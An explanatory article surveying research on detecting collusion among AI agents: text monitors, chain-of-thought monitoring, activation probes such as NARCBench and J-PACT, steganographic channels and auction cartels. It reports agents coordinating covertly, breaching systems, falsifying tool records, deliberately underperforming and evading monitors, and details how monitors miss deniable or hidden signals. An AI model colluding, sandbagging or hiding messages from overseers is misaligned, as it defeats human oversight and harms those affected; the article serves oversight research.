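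Six testers, who could see the monitor's scores, spent two months attacking successive versions of it. They found ways to make related requests look unrelated, which led Brown and colleagues to change the design. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but beyond a certain length, longer conversations did not improve detection. This supports the case for reading agents together, although Brown and colleagues concede that a determined attacker can still hide evidence.

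In the experiments, attackers deliberately kept the workers ignorant of the plan. Agents that collude knowingly might reveal more, since each could mention it. A more basic obstacle to detecting price cartels is that somebody has to hold all the logs. A developer can link accounts on its own service, but if two competing shops buy their agents from different developers, each developer may see only its own customer's logs.

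### What OpenAI found when it reread its logs

After the July incident, OpenAI used its monitors to review the reasoning, actions and outputs in millions of past runs. In a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI describes agents' use of improvised channels in training as rare. Still, noticing the rise during training in May and June might have given weeks of warning.

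A monitor probably would not have shown this at the time. OpenAI had improved its monitor's recall, the share of real cases it catches, for the types of behaviour the investigation had uncovered. In May, few people would have thought to search a store of software packages for notes between agents. Hindsight could also distort the trend. If late cases resembled the July conduct more than early ones did, a monitor adapted to July would catch a larger share of the late ones, and the measured rate would rise faster than the behaviour did. A fairer test would use a monitor as it stood before the incident.

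OpenAI also claims that the safeguards it uses for customers would have flagged the July conduct. It had left them off during the evaluation to measure what the models could do without restrictions. It says its classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity work would have marked the agents' output as unsafe. It also tried its "auto-review" system, in which another model checks commands that need elevated permissions before they run. In preliminary experiments, this system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

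The classifier result is weak evidence about coordination. The agents' task in the evaluation was to break into software, so a classifier that flags such work would have flagged an obedient agent as well as a colluding one. The auto-review result is better evidence because it concerns particular actions. But OpenAI tested the system on runs it already knew were part of the attack, so the test cannot show how often the system would interrupt honest work.

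OpenAI believes that its chain-of-thought monitoring, as deployed in late August, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would be ample warning under the 30-minute rule, but OpenAI had revised and expanded the monitoring after the incident. Its earlier monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding work but did not run on these evaluations, so the July incident did not test how well they worked. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, uses tools in training or evaluations.

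No outsider has confirmed these claims. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards, and their experience suggests caution about automated reading. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained some falsified tool records, and a classifier they ran over every transcript missed several cases.

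### Chains of thought that reveal less

The July agents wrote their plans down, but later models may not. A 2025 paper co-authored by several OpenAI researchers described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

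The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial". *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* reproduces further passages of the card, in which OpenAI says it tested the model with and without an incentive to evade monitoring. OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from the tests with an incentive. It has seen no sign that Astra conceals reasoning inside unrelated text, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that require little reasoning.

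OpenAI also reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This may well reflect better behaviour, but a fall in flags is weaker evidence when the model has also become less likely to reveal its own misbehaviour. OpenAI has added monitoring wherever outside customers' copies of Astra use tools, but each chain of thought it reads is likely to reveal less.

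Looped Transformers run a model's calculations through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' fear that other developers would take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

Training can have a similar effect on messages between agents. Anderson warns that if a grader penalises collusion that otherwise earns a high reward, agents are under pressure to collude more subtly. Limits on message length may also make messages harder for people to read. He recommends monitors that are different models from the agents, ideally from another family, because copies of one model may fail together.

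### Partners who find each other in the open

An overseer without access to the agents' chain of thought has to rely on their messages. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the messages reveal at the earliest stage of collusion, when agents do not yet know who their partners might be.

Three, five or seven agents shared a simulated company chat about a software project. Two were schemers, whose secret task was to find each other. Neither knew how many other schemers there were, if any. The other agents were told to do their work and flag suspicious behaviour. In each of up to 15 rounds, every agent posted a public message and could write in a private scratchpad. Each schemer could make one private, final choice, naming a partner or declaring that there was none. A trial counted as a success, or "handshake", if the schemers named each other.

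Kaushik and colleagues ran 30 trials for each combination of model and group size. The schemers received general guidance on how to signal deniably in one version and had to devise their own approach in the other.

| Model | Guidance on signalling | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 70% | 43% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 93% | 57% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
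| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 90% | 83% | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | 43% | 13% | 3% |
| Random guessing | – | 25% | 6% | 3% |

Only Gemini succeeded without guidance. Claude often avoided signalling because of the risk of detection, and GPT-5.1 mostly waited for the other schemer to reveal itself. The ordinary agents flagged no one in any trial.

The researchers then gave the public messages to three kinds of monitor. One scored each message on its own, another kept notes as the conversation went on, and the third read the whole conversation afterwards. They used AUROC to measure how well the scores separated schemers from ordinary agents. AUROC is the chance that a random schemer scores higher than a random ordinary agent, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Gemini without guidance, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.70 across nine combinations of monitor type and model.

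At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of ordinary agents, the nine monitors caught at least one schemer in 17 to 45 per cent of the successful unguided handshakes. Even after reading the whole public conversation, a Gemini monitor caught 22 per cent and a Claude monitor 38 per cent. The same two monitors had caught 82 and 78 per cent when the Gemini schemers had guidance, so tests with scripted colluders may greatly overstate a monitor's ability. Describing the schemers' typical strategies to the monitors raised the range for unguided handshakes only slightly, to between 27 and 54 per cent.

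If false flags were independent, a monitor that wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest agents would flag at least one agent in about 30 per cent of honest groups of seven.

None of the monitors could read the scratchpads, which Kaushik and colleagues used to reconstruct the schemers' strategies. A monitor that could read the scratchpads might have done much better. The result therefore weakens the case for reading messages alone, but it does not show how much reading the agents' private reasoning would help.

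A second experiment examined why monitors hold back. A schemer sent a public message to a known accomplice, proposing more or less openly that they take money from a third player, and a model in the role of a police officer could fine the schemer. Kaushik and colleagues describe the messages that work for the schemer as those for which

θ_C ≤ E(m, S) < θ_D

where E(m, S) is the strength of the evidence that message m provides in situation S, θ_C is the level at which the accomplice joins in, and θ_D is the level at which the officer punishes. In 81 to 99 per cent of the reasoning they examined, the officers recognised a vague message as an attempt to collude. They nevertheless imposed smaller fines than for an open proposal, and where they held back, they cited the message's deniability. Accomplices still joined in almost as often as after an open proposal.

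If this holds more widely, a monitor that understands language better will not be enough, because the officers mostly understood the messages but lacked grounds to punish. An overseer could still start a graduated response with closer scrutiny, which requires less evidence than a fine. However, it would then scrutinize more of the honest agents too.

These experiments are artificial, as Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge. The schemers colluded because their instructions gave them that role, and finding a partner does no harm by itself. An overseer who misses this first contact may still catch the pair when they begin to plan or act.

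Other collusion may leave no text to read. Q-learning programs exchange no messages and write no reasoning. The experiments by Nakamura and colleagues weakly suggested that language models may also coordinate without saying so. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) suggests that such unspoken collusion may limit what any monitor can learn from transcripts.

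## The view that the models' internal activity reveals it

An agent that hides a message in an ordinary remark has to compose the remark, and its partner has to decode it. Both steps require computation inside a language model, even if nobody could find the message in the text. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, therefore want to monitor that computation. Suppose two bidding agents have agreed that a complaint about the weather means "bid high". A text monitor can examine only the complaint. But the partner's model still has to turn the complaint into a bid, while the honest agents in the conversation process the same words without doing this.

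Comparing agents' internal activity may also reveal collusion. Two colluders may each look only slightly unusual but resemble each other in a way that no other pair in the group does. This resemblance could help detect them, perhaps even when nobody knows beforehand what form the collusion will take.

### Activations, probes and AUROC

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes a list of several thousand numbers, the activations, and revises the list in dozens of successive layers. People can rarely interpret a single activation, but the whole pattern may differ between colluding and non-colluding agents.

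A linear probe measures such a difference with a weighted sum. Researchers collect activations from agents they know to be colluding and from agents they know to be honest. A standard statistical procedure, logistic regression, then finds the weights that best separate the two groups. An agent's score is

s = z · d = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where z is the list of activations, rescaled to a common range, and d the list of weights. With only two activations and weights of 0.8 and 0.6, an agent with activations 2 and 1 would score 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. An agent with activations −1 and 0.5 would score −0.5.

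Suppose a probe gives three colluders scores of 2.2, 1.4 and 0.3, and three honest agents scores of 0.9, −0.2 and −0.5. The colluder scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a colluder and an honest agent, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. This figure measures how well the probe ranks agents and does not depend on a threshold. An overseer who wants no false alarms has to set the threshold above 0.9, and can then catch only two of the three colluders.

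### NARCBench

NARCBench is a benchmark for this kind of detection, first published in April 2026 and since revised. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* describes its three tiers of scenarios, which the researchers ran with and without collusion.

The Core tier has 50 committee decisions from 17 fields. In one, four agents decide which of two patients gets a liver. Two have private instructions to favour the patient with the worse prognosis, as a hospital benefactor wants, and not to mention the benefactor. The Transfer tier has six other kinds of task, such as getting a security flaw past code reviewers or hyping a stock. In the Stego tier, four agents play blackjack. One counts cards and signals the count to a partner through table talk, using a code the two have just invented, and the partner sizes its bets accordingly.

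The researchers trained their probes on Core alone. They tested the probes on Core fields left out of the training, and then on Transfer and Stego, which were entirely new.

A probe scores each agent separately, but the overseer needs a single verdict on the group. The four agents might score 2.2, 1.8, 0.2 and −0.2, for example. The researchers compared five ways of turning such scores into a verdict.

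- Peak Suspicion takes the highest score, 2.2.
- Deception Split subtracts the average of the bottom two from the average of the top two, which gives 2.0 − 0 = 2.0. It assumes that exactly two agents collude.
- The Asymmetry Probe feeds four summary figures (the variance, the range, the split and the mean) into a second classifier.
- Sorted Concatenation orders the agents by score, joins their full lists of activations end to end, compresses the result to 50 numbers and classifies that.
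- Activation Alignment ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are, averaged over all pairs.

Statistical theory supports the first two methods under simplified assumptions. Peak Suspicion suits a group in which one colluder stands out, and Deception Split suits a group in which a known number of colluders stand out. The researchers know of no test that is best for every coalition size and signal strength, and their results are consistent with this. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the five methods.

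| Model | Core | Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

The results in the Stego column are the best argument for examining the models' internal activity. Language models that read the table talk could not tell colluding games from honest ones without examples. Even with some examples from the probes' training data, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of the 20 colluding games. For every model, at least one probing method separated colluding games from honest ones almost perfectly.

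But the upper end of each range comes from whichever method happened to work best, and an overseer has to choose a method beforehand. Activation Alignment was the best method on Stego for GPT-OSS-20B and the worst for DeepSeek-R1. On Transfer, the results also varied by task. With Qwen3-32B, Peak Suspicion had an AUROC of 1.00 on code review. On a software pipeline its AUROC was 0.32, so it usually ranked the honest groups as more suspicious than the colluding ones.

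A method with a good AUROC can also miss most colluding runs when few false alarms are allowed. On Transfer, the best method caught 38 per cent of colluding runs at a threshold meant to allow 1 per cent false alarms. Transfer has only 36 honest runs, so in practice that threshold allowed no false alarms, and zero in 36 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8 per cent. When the researchers put two colluders among eight agents instead of four, the AUROC on Transfer fell to between 0.45 and 0.64, although it stayed near 1.00 on Stego.

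### Words that the model does not write

A probe's score gives no reason for suspicion. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, tried to find out what colluding agents have in mind, in the limited sense of which words their activations favour. They used the Jacobian lens, a technique that Gurnee and colleagues had introduced earlier that year. It rests on the average

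J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t) ]

where h_ℓ(t) stands for the activations in a middle layer ℓ at token t, and h_final(t′) for those in the last layer at the same or a later token t′. The derivative measures how much a small change in the middle layer would alter the last one. Averaged over many prompts, it gives a rough translation from the middle layer to the last, where the model chooses its words. Researchers can then list the words that an activation disposes the model to say, whether or not it says them. The J-space consists of all the activations that a weighted sum of a few such word directions, at most 25, can reproduce.

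Molinari and Bettineschi applied the lens to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model with 284 billion parameters, as it played all the agents in NARCBench. They took the ten strongest words in each of 20 middle layers just before each Core colluder began its reply. The lists contained a word connected with misrepresentation, concealment or remorse for 86 of 100 colluders, compared with 33 of the same agents when they had honest instructions. In 35 of 50 colluding runs, the two colluders shared such a word that neither honest agent had. In 4 of 50 honest runs, some pair of agents shared such a word that the others did not have.

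These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Molinari and Bettineschi built the word groups from words that were unusually common in the colluders' lists, so the 86 per cent partly reflects that selection. The remorse group separated the agents best, with 51 colluders against 3 honest counterparts. It consists mostly of words like "apologies" and "regret", which models also use to begin a refusal, so some of these colluders may have been close to declining the task.

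The blackjack experiment is more convincing because it involved an intervention. When the card counter signalled a low, neutral or high count, the partner's word lists contained words typical of the correct range in 41 to 62 per cent of hands. For an agent with honest instructions at the same table, the figure was at most 10 per cent for any range. Molinari and Bettineschi then swapped the strengths of "Negative" and "HOT", the labels for low and high counts, in the partner's activations, leaving the final token, where the answer emerges, unchanged. The partner misread 2 per cent of low hands as high without the swap, 30 per cent with it, and 57 per cent when the swap was a quarter stronger. Swapping random words had no such effect, so the partner evidently used these activations to decode the signal.

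### Comparing pairs without labelled examples

A supervised probe needs labelled examples of collusion, which exist only for tactics that someone has foreseen. Molinari and Bettineschi therefore propose the Jacobian Pair Contrast (J-PACT), which needs no labelled examples. It looks for words that two agents share more strongly with each other than with the rest of the group.

The method first expresses each agent's activations as a weighted list of words and converts the weights into shares that add up to 1. For a word c and agents i and j, it then calculates

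g_ij = √(z_i · z_j)

where z_i is the share of c in agent i's list. Suppose "fake" has a share of 0.09 for one agent and 0.04 for another, so that g is 0.06. If the word has a share of 0.01 for each of the other two agents, the first agent has a g of 0.03 with each outsider and the second a g of 0.02, an average of 0.025. The pair's excess is 0.06 − 0.025 = 0.035. J-PACT averages such excesses over words, layers and turns, and the pair with the highest average determines the group's score. A word that the task brings to every agent's mind cancels out.

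| Mean AUROC over four open models | Core | Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probes (average of the five methods) | 0.993 | 0.729 | 0.999 |
| J-PACT | 0.921 | 0.519 | 0.991 |
| Fixed list of 18 suspicious words | 0.745 | 0.652 | 1.000 |

The four models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. On Core, the probes' AUROC was 0.493 above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and J-PACT's was 0.421 above it, or 85 per cent as much. J-PACT's AUROC on Core fell to 0.78 with one round of discussion instead of three, so it benefits from a longer record. When J-PACT flagged a Core run, it almost always divided the four agents correctly into two pairs. But it compares the pairs with each other and cannot tell which is guilty, so an investigator would have to examine all four agents.

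On Transfer, J-PACT was no better than guessing. It assumes that honest agents are interchangeable, but in Transfer they have different jobs. Two honest code reviewers share words that the programmer does not use, because both are reviewing. This limitation is serious because most working teams of agents divide up jobs this way.

The word list in the last row of the table, which includes "signal", "decode" and "partner", separated the blackjack games perfectly. An agent with instructions to signal a partner would have such words in its activations before it signalled anything. The Core results raise a similar doubt. In this comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Flash processed transcripts that the NARCBench researchers had released. Supervised probes on its activations reached 0.984, even though it had not written the conversations or decided to collude in any of them.

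### Three ways to overrate a monitor

In NARCBench, every colluder had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* examines how much of the reported accuracy depends on this and on two other features of the tests. The study reran the 50 Core scenarios with groups of three to eight agents, all played by Qwen3-14B. The agents discussed a case for four rounds and then voted. The reruns included 1,000 attempts at collusion and 1,900 innocent discussions.

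A monitor's score can be misleading if the monitor sees the outcome. If researchers count only successful collusion, every positive case contains votes for the colluders' option. A rule that flags any group with such a vote had an AUROC of 0.990 without access to activations or reasoning. Researchers can control for this by scoring every attempt, successful or not, before the vote. With that control, the rule detected none of the attempts, and the AUROC of two language models that read the discussion fell from 0.97 to 0.67. It is unclear how far this problem affects NARCBench. Its researchers kept only Core runs in which both colluders voted as planned, but their paper describes the Core activations in one place as from the discussion and in another as from the final recommendation.

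The more damaging pitfall is that the two detectors tested responded mainly to the presence of an instruction to collude. As a control, the researchers added refusers, agents that received the same instruction along with a note that they had decided against it. The refusers declined in private. A probe trained in the NARCBench manner could not tell colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46. The researchers also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose activations depart from normal, and it flagged 88 per cent of colluders and 85 per cent of refusers.

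One remedy is to include refusers among the innocent examples in training. A probe trained this way caught 86 per cent of attempts before the vote, with 1 per cent false alarms, and separated colluders from refusers perfectly (an AUROC of 1.00). But it might have been detecting the refusers' note, so the researchers deleted the instruction, the note and the private messages from the context and recomputed the activations for the same public replies. The AUROC fell to 0.61. In three repetitions, with other models or a code-review task, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80.

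Deleting the instruction also gives the probe a kind of input it was not trained on, which could explain part of the fall. Another result suggests that the unfamiliar input does not explain all of the fall. In some episodes, colluders with the usual instruction neither made a private deal nor voted for their option, and the probe still flagged 59 per cent of them.

The last pitfall is the comparison with text monitors. In 57 per cent of attempts, no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote, so there was little for a text monitor to find. As a control, the researchers estimated the most that the public record could reveal by labelling the position each message took and training a classifier on the labels. It caught 5 per cent of attempts at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. They treat this as a ceiling for text monitors, but a simple word-count classifier caught 20 per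 cent and one of the language models caught 25 per cent, so other cues in the wording must have helped. The probe's large lead still came mostly from access to a private instruction. A monitor that could read the same instruction, or the agents' chains of thought, would be a fairer comparison.

### What is left of the accuracy

Removing these advantages weakens the probes, but they still do better than chance. The researchers gave another set of agents the collusion instruction and told them they could choose whether to follow it. By a broad count, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. A probe trained on clear cases of joining and refusing cannot rely on the instruction to tell them apart, because both groups received it.

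| Test | Probe trained with refusers as innocent cases | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers, full context (AUROC) | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with instruction and private messages removed (AUROC) | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Free choice: those who joined against those who refused (AUROC) | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Attempts caught before the vote at 1% false alarms | 86% | 19–45%, depending on the innocent cases in training |

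The activations contain information about the decision, but not yet enough for a dependable alarm. Adding more examples of agents that joined did not help. The probe's worst false alarms came from honest agents that had agreed privately to check the evidence together, which suggests that it partly detects private agreement of any kind.

The researchers also trained a collusive goal into a model's weights by fine-tuning it on earlier colluders' replies, so that no prompt mentioned the goal. Agents with these weights voted for the wrong option 96 per cent of the time in a pilot, while agents fine-tuned on honest coordinators' replies never did. Both probes ranked the two kinds of agent well, with AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.93, including on messages written before any colluder had argued for the option in public. Their thresholds worked less well. The probe trained with refusers flagged every colluding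 group but also 21 to 28 per cent of honest ones, while the probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but flagged only 14 per cent of colluding groups. The test covered ten scenarios, and the probes may have detected traces of the colluders' style rather than a goal.

The researchers think collusion probes mostly detect a collusive goal that the agent has not refused, wherever that goal came from. The probes would therefore be useful when the overseer cannot see the goal's source, for example when an attacker has hidden an instruction in a document that the agent reads. They would be less useful to an overseer who has the agent's full prompt and can read the instruction there.

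### Collusion that nobody asked for

Overseers worry most about agents that collude without being told to. Both groups of researchers tested their probes on a task by Shi and colleagues in which two agents check each other's work. A software fault cuts their messages short, so neither agent can see enough to verify the other's work, but they sometimes approve it anyway.

The NARCBench researchers ran this task with Qwen3 and counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive. Three of their five methods did no better than chance, while Activation Alignment scored 0.64 and Sorted Concatenation scored 0.73. A language model found explicit coordination in the text of only 2 of the 229 rounds, so internal monitoring would be most valuable in cases like this. The researchers concede that some of the agents may simply have judged badly rather than colluded.

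*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* reports an AUROC of 0.50 for its own probe on episodes released by Shi and colleagues. A simple word-based classifier reached 0.89 on the same episodes because the agents discussed the collusion openly. The two sets of transcripts evidently differ in how much the agents wrote down, but a probe trained on instructed colluders did not transfer well to either set. An agent that drifts into approving a partner's work may have little in common internally with one instructed to deceive a committee.

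None of these experiments involved sellers that learn to keep prices high by watching each other. The method also can't be used on the Q-learning programs in the pricing studies, which have no language-model activations to probe.

Probes transfer more easily between two tasks in which the agents were instructed to collude. When a probe trained on committee decisions was applied to code review, its AUROC stayed at 0.99, and in the other direction it was 0.97. The false-alarm rate rose from the intended 1 per cent to 2.5 and 4 per cent. An overseer can correct this by resetting the threshold on honest runs of the new task, without any examples of collusion.

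Agents may also try to evade the probe. In the committee task, one version of the monitor caught 87 per cent of attempts normally, 71 per cent when the agents knew about it, and 55 per cent when the colluders were also instructed to evade it. Most of the loss came from a general fall in scores, so a new threshold recovered much of it. The warning to these agents was only one sentence long, and nobody in either study trained agents to defeat a probe.

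### Who can look inside

Probes need the activations of every agent in the group, which are available only to someone who holds the models' weights or whose software runs the models. The NARCBench paper lists several parties that qualify: a company that runs its own team of agents on open models, an evaluator with privileged access before release, and a developer that monitors the models it offers to customers. A firm that rents a closed model through an interface receives only text, so it can't use probes.

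The condition is hardest to meet where the agents belong to competitors. If the agents come from different developers, those developers could in principle exchange scores without revealing their weights, but each would have its own probe, so they would first have to put the scores on a common scale. J-PACT would not work with such agents, because it compares agents that run on the same model. A competition authority that holds only price records cannot use any of these methods without the developers' cooperation.

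Activations are lost after a run unless someone stores them. An investigator who arrives later can recompute them, but only with the model's weights and the agent's full context, including its private instructions. With that material, the investigator could usually read an instruction to collude directly. They would need a probe mainly for agents that had no such instruction, and probes have so far performed worst on those agents.

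## The view that some coordination cannot be told from innocent behaviour

Price tests, text monitors and probes all miss some collusion. Better engineering may reduce how much they miss, but sceptics argue that they will always miss some.

1. A monitor can separate two behaviours only if they differ in what it observes.
2. Some harmful coordination does not differ from innocent behaviour in what a given monitor observes.

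If both are true, a monitor of that kind will never do better than guessing at detecting such coordination, however long it watches, so its alerts could not serve as an early warning.

The first premise is close to a theorem. Let P be the distribution of the monitor's observations when the agents are innocent, meaning how likely each possible log is, and let Q be the distribution when they collude. Whatever rule the monitor uses,

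detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ d(P, Q)

where d is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities, taken over all possible observations. Suppose innocent agents send three kinds of message 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time, and colluders send them 40, 30 and 30 per cent of the time. Then d is 10 percentage points. A monitor that sees one message and wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent agents can flag at most 15 per cent of colluders. If d is zero, it flags 5 per cent of both.

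The second premise is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it differs between messages and prices.

### Messages with hidden content

Research on secret collusion usually assumes that two agents share something the overseer lacks, such as a key or a convention, and that the overseer reads every message but does not change any. Hidden content is statistically indistinguishable if the distribution of texts is the same with and without it. No reader can then detect it from the text alone, not even a future model far more capable than the agents. A weaker form, computational indistinguishability, allows the distributions to differ as long as no feasible computation can detect the difference.

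*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) showed that leading language models were getting better at hiding information from overseers, and that countermeasures such as monitoring and paraphrasing had limits.

Since then, *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) has shown that some agents can pass on secrets without agreeing on a code in advance. In a simulated security incident, one agent knew which of four network connections was malicious and was told to keep this confidential, but the team scored only if the other agent blocked that connection. After 60 rounds, pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents chose correctly in 98.8 per cent of final checks, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and a monitor approved every final message. But with GPT-5.6 Luna as the sender, the receiver did no better than guessing, and the monitor rejected nearly all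 of Claude Sonnet 5's final messages. The experiment does not prove that the messages cannot be told from innocent ones, because the monitor read each message without the earlier exchanges. A fresh receiver without that history could not recover the secret either.

*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) examined how closely a leak has to resemble innocent behaviour to go undetected. In the experiment, a sender agent read incident records and told another agent which of 16 routes each incident should take. The records also contained a private fact that the task did not require. In all 8,192 test rounds, one version of the sender revealed this fact to anyone who knew how to read its messages. Its routing was almost as accurate as an honest sender's (98.6 against 98.9 per cent), so its performance did not reveal the leak.

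General-purpose monitors had an AUROC of about 0.5 against this sender. A monitor built for this leak reached 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 on sets of 16 messages. So even a small difference in distribution can expose a leak if the monitor is designed to detect it and has enough messages to analyse. Against a second version of the sender that matched the honest distribution more closely, the same monitor's AUROC fell to 0.54, although the private fact could still be recovered in 97.7 per cent of rounds.

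In a longer exchange, a colluder's messages must match honest behaviour across the whole conversation to avoid detection. If honest agents choose between two phrases at random each time, and a colluder's second choice always repeats its first, each message looks normal on its own but the two together do not. A colluder with a long history therefore has more chances to reveal itself.

To look for departures from normal text, overseers need to know what normal text is. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that this is circular for a model's written reasoning, since collecting a benign sample requires already knowing which texts are benign. Current detectors mostly look for text that seems odd, so they can flag harmless by-products of training and miss hidden content that looks ordinary.

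In practice, collusion can escape detection without being perfectly hidden. Kaushik and colleagues tested monitors on agents seeking partners in a company chat. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the monitors caught fewer than half of the successful contacts in 31 of 36 combinations of monitor and test condition. Many of those monitors still did better than guessing, so the result is evidence that the monitors were weak rather than that detection has a permanent limit.

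Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that an overseer who limits a hidden channel's capacity, instead of trying to detect the channel, may leave the worst-case harm almost unchanged. Suppose the restrictions leave room for one hidden yes or no about each medical file. A faulty program would leak an arbitrary scrap of the file, but a strategic agent could use the same capacity to reveal whether the patient has a particular diagnosis. Schroeder de Witt concludes that a limit on information implies a limit on harm only if the sender is not strategic, the agents have no shared sense of which fact matters, or the remaining capacity is too small even for that fact.

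This argument is conceptual, and no experiment supports it. It also applies better to leaks than to cartels. One bit of information may be enough to start a cartel, but the members then have to charge higher prices, which customers can see.

### Bids that look competitive one at a time

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, a preprint from July 2026, describes harmful coordination in which no individual price or bid record looks suspicious. It considers auctions in which agents bid for one item and the seller receives the highest bid, so the coordination harms the seller. An agent's marginal distribution is how often it bids each amount, without considering what the others bid. The joint distribution also includes which bids occur together.

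Suppose two agents each bid every amount between $0 and $100 equally often. If they bid independently, the higher bid averages about $67. If their bids always match, it averages $50, and the seller loses a quarter of the revenue. Each agent's own record has the same distribution in both cases, so an observer can detect the difference only by checking how the two records depend on each other.

A price-level test compares one agent's prices or bids with a competitive benchmark. Its size is the probability that it raises an alarm when there is no collusion, and its power is the probability that it raises one when there is. If the agent's record has the same distribution either way, then

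power = Pr(alarm | collusion) = Pr(alarm | competition) = size

When colluding bidders cannot be told from competitive ones, a test with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent flags 50 of every 1,000 bidders in either group, so a flag is not evidence of collusion. More data does not help, because the two rates are equal for a record of any length. In simulations with 20,000 rounds, a set of tests on single bidders flagged 2 per cent of fully dependent cases, while a test that compared pairs of bidders flagged all of them.

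The result holds only if each bidder's record also looks normal over time. If a common influence persists from one round to the next, it leaves a pattern that even a single-bidder test can find. The colluders also do not necessarily gain when the seller's revenue falls, since they may lose more auctions to outsiders. In the preprint's simulations, the colluders gained whenever the outsiders' bids also varied in ways that public information could not explain.

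Regret audits fail for a different reason. Honest agents in this market have some regret because part of each bid is random, so an audit has to tolerate that much regret to pass them. In one simulated setting, honest bidding had a regret of about 0.008 a round and strongly dependent bidding about 0.002, so any audit that passed the first would also pass the second. The preprint offers simulations rather than a general proof, and the result depends on the variation in honest bids really being noise. The audit by Hartline and colleagues also never compares sellers with each other.

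Dependence of this kind can arise without an agreement if two firms use the same language model, because its copies may respond alike to the same public information. To measure this, researchers had 20 models from 19 developers bid under three different prompts each, then removed the part of each bid that the order's visible features could explain. The remainder had an average correlation of 0.053 between copies of one model and 0.0001 between different models. The correlation between copies was very small but statistically distinguishable from zero, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.030 to 0.078. It fell to about zero when the researchers raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random. Several of the models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were more than two years old, so current agents may behave differently.

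### When honest bidders move together

An overseer who holds everyone's bids can compare them in pairs, a standard way to screen for human cartels. But honest bids may also move together. One firm may lawfully bid under several names, and rivals may buy the same software. Hartline adds that sellers' private information can be correlated, as when two hotels each learn of an upcoming conference, and that regulation has to let them use it to set prices.

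The preprint reports how far this limits a pairwise screen in a deployed auction. Ethereum, a public blockchain, adds transactions in blocks. Specialised bidders called builders compete to supply each block, and the winning bid goes to the participant whose turn it is to propose one. The data covered 24 days, 77,684 bids and 39 builders.

If honest builders bid independently, a screen with 20,000 rounds of data could treat a correlation above about 0.03 as suspicious. In the actual data, a screen that wrongly flagged only 5 per cent of presumably honest pairs needed a much higher threshold. The threshold was 0.81 after excluding pairs known to belong to one operator, and 0.50 after also excluding pairs that bid at nearly the same time, which were assumed to share infrastructure.

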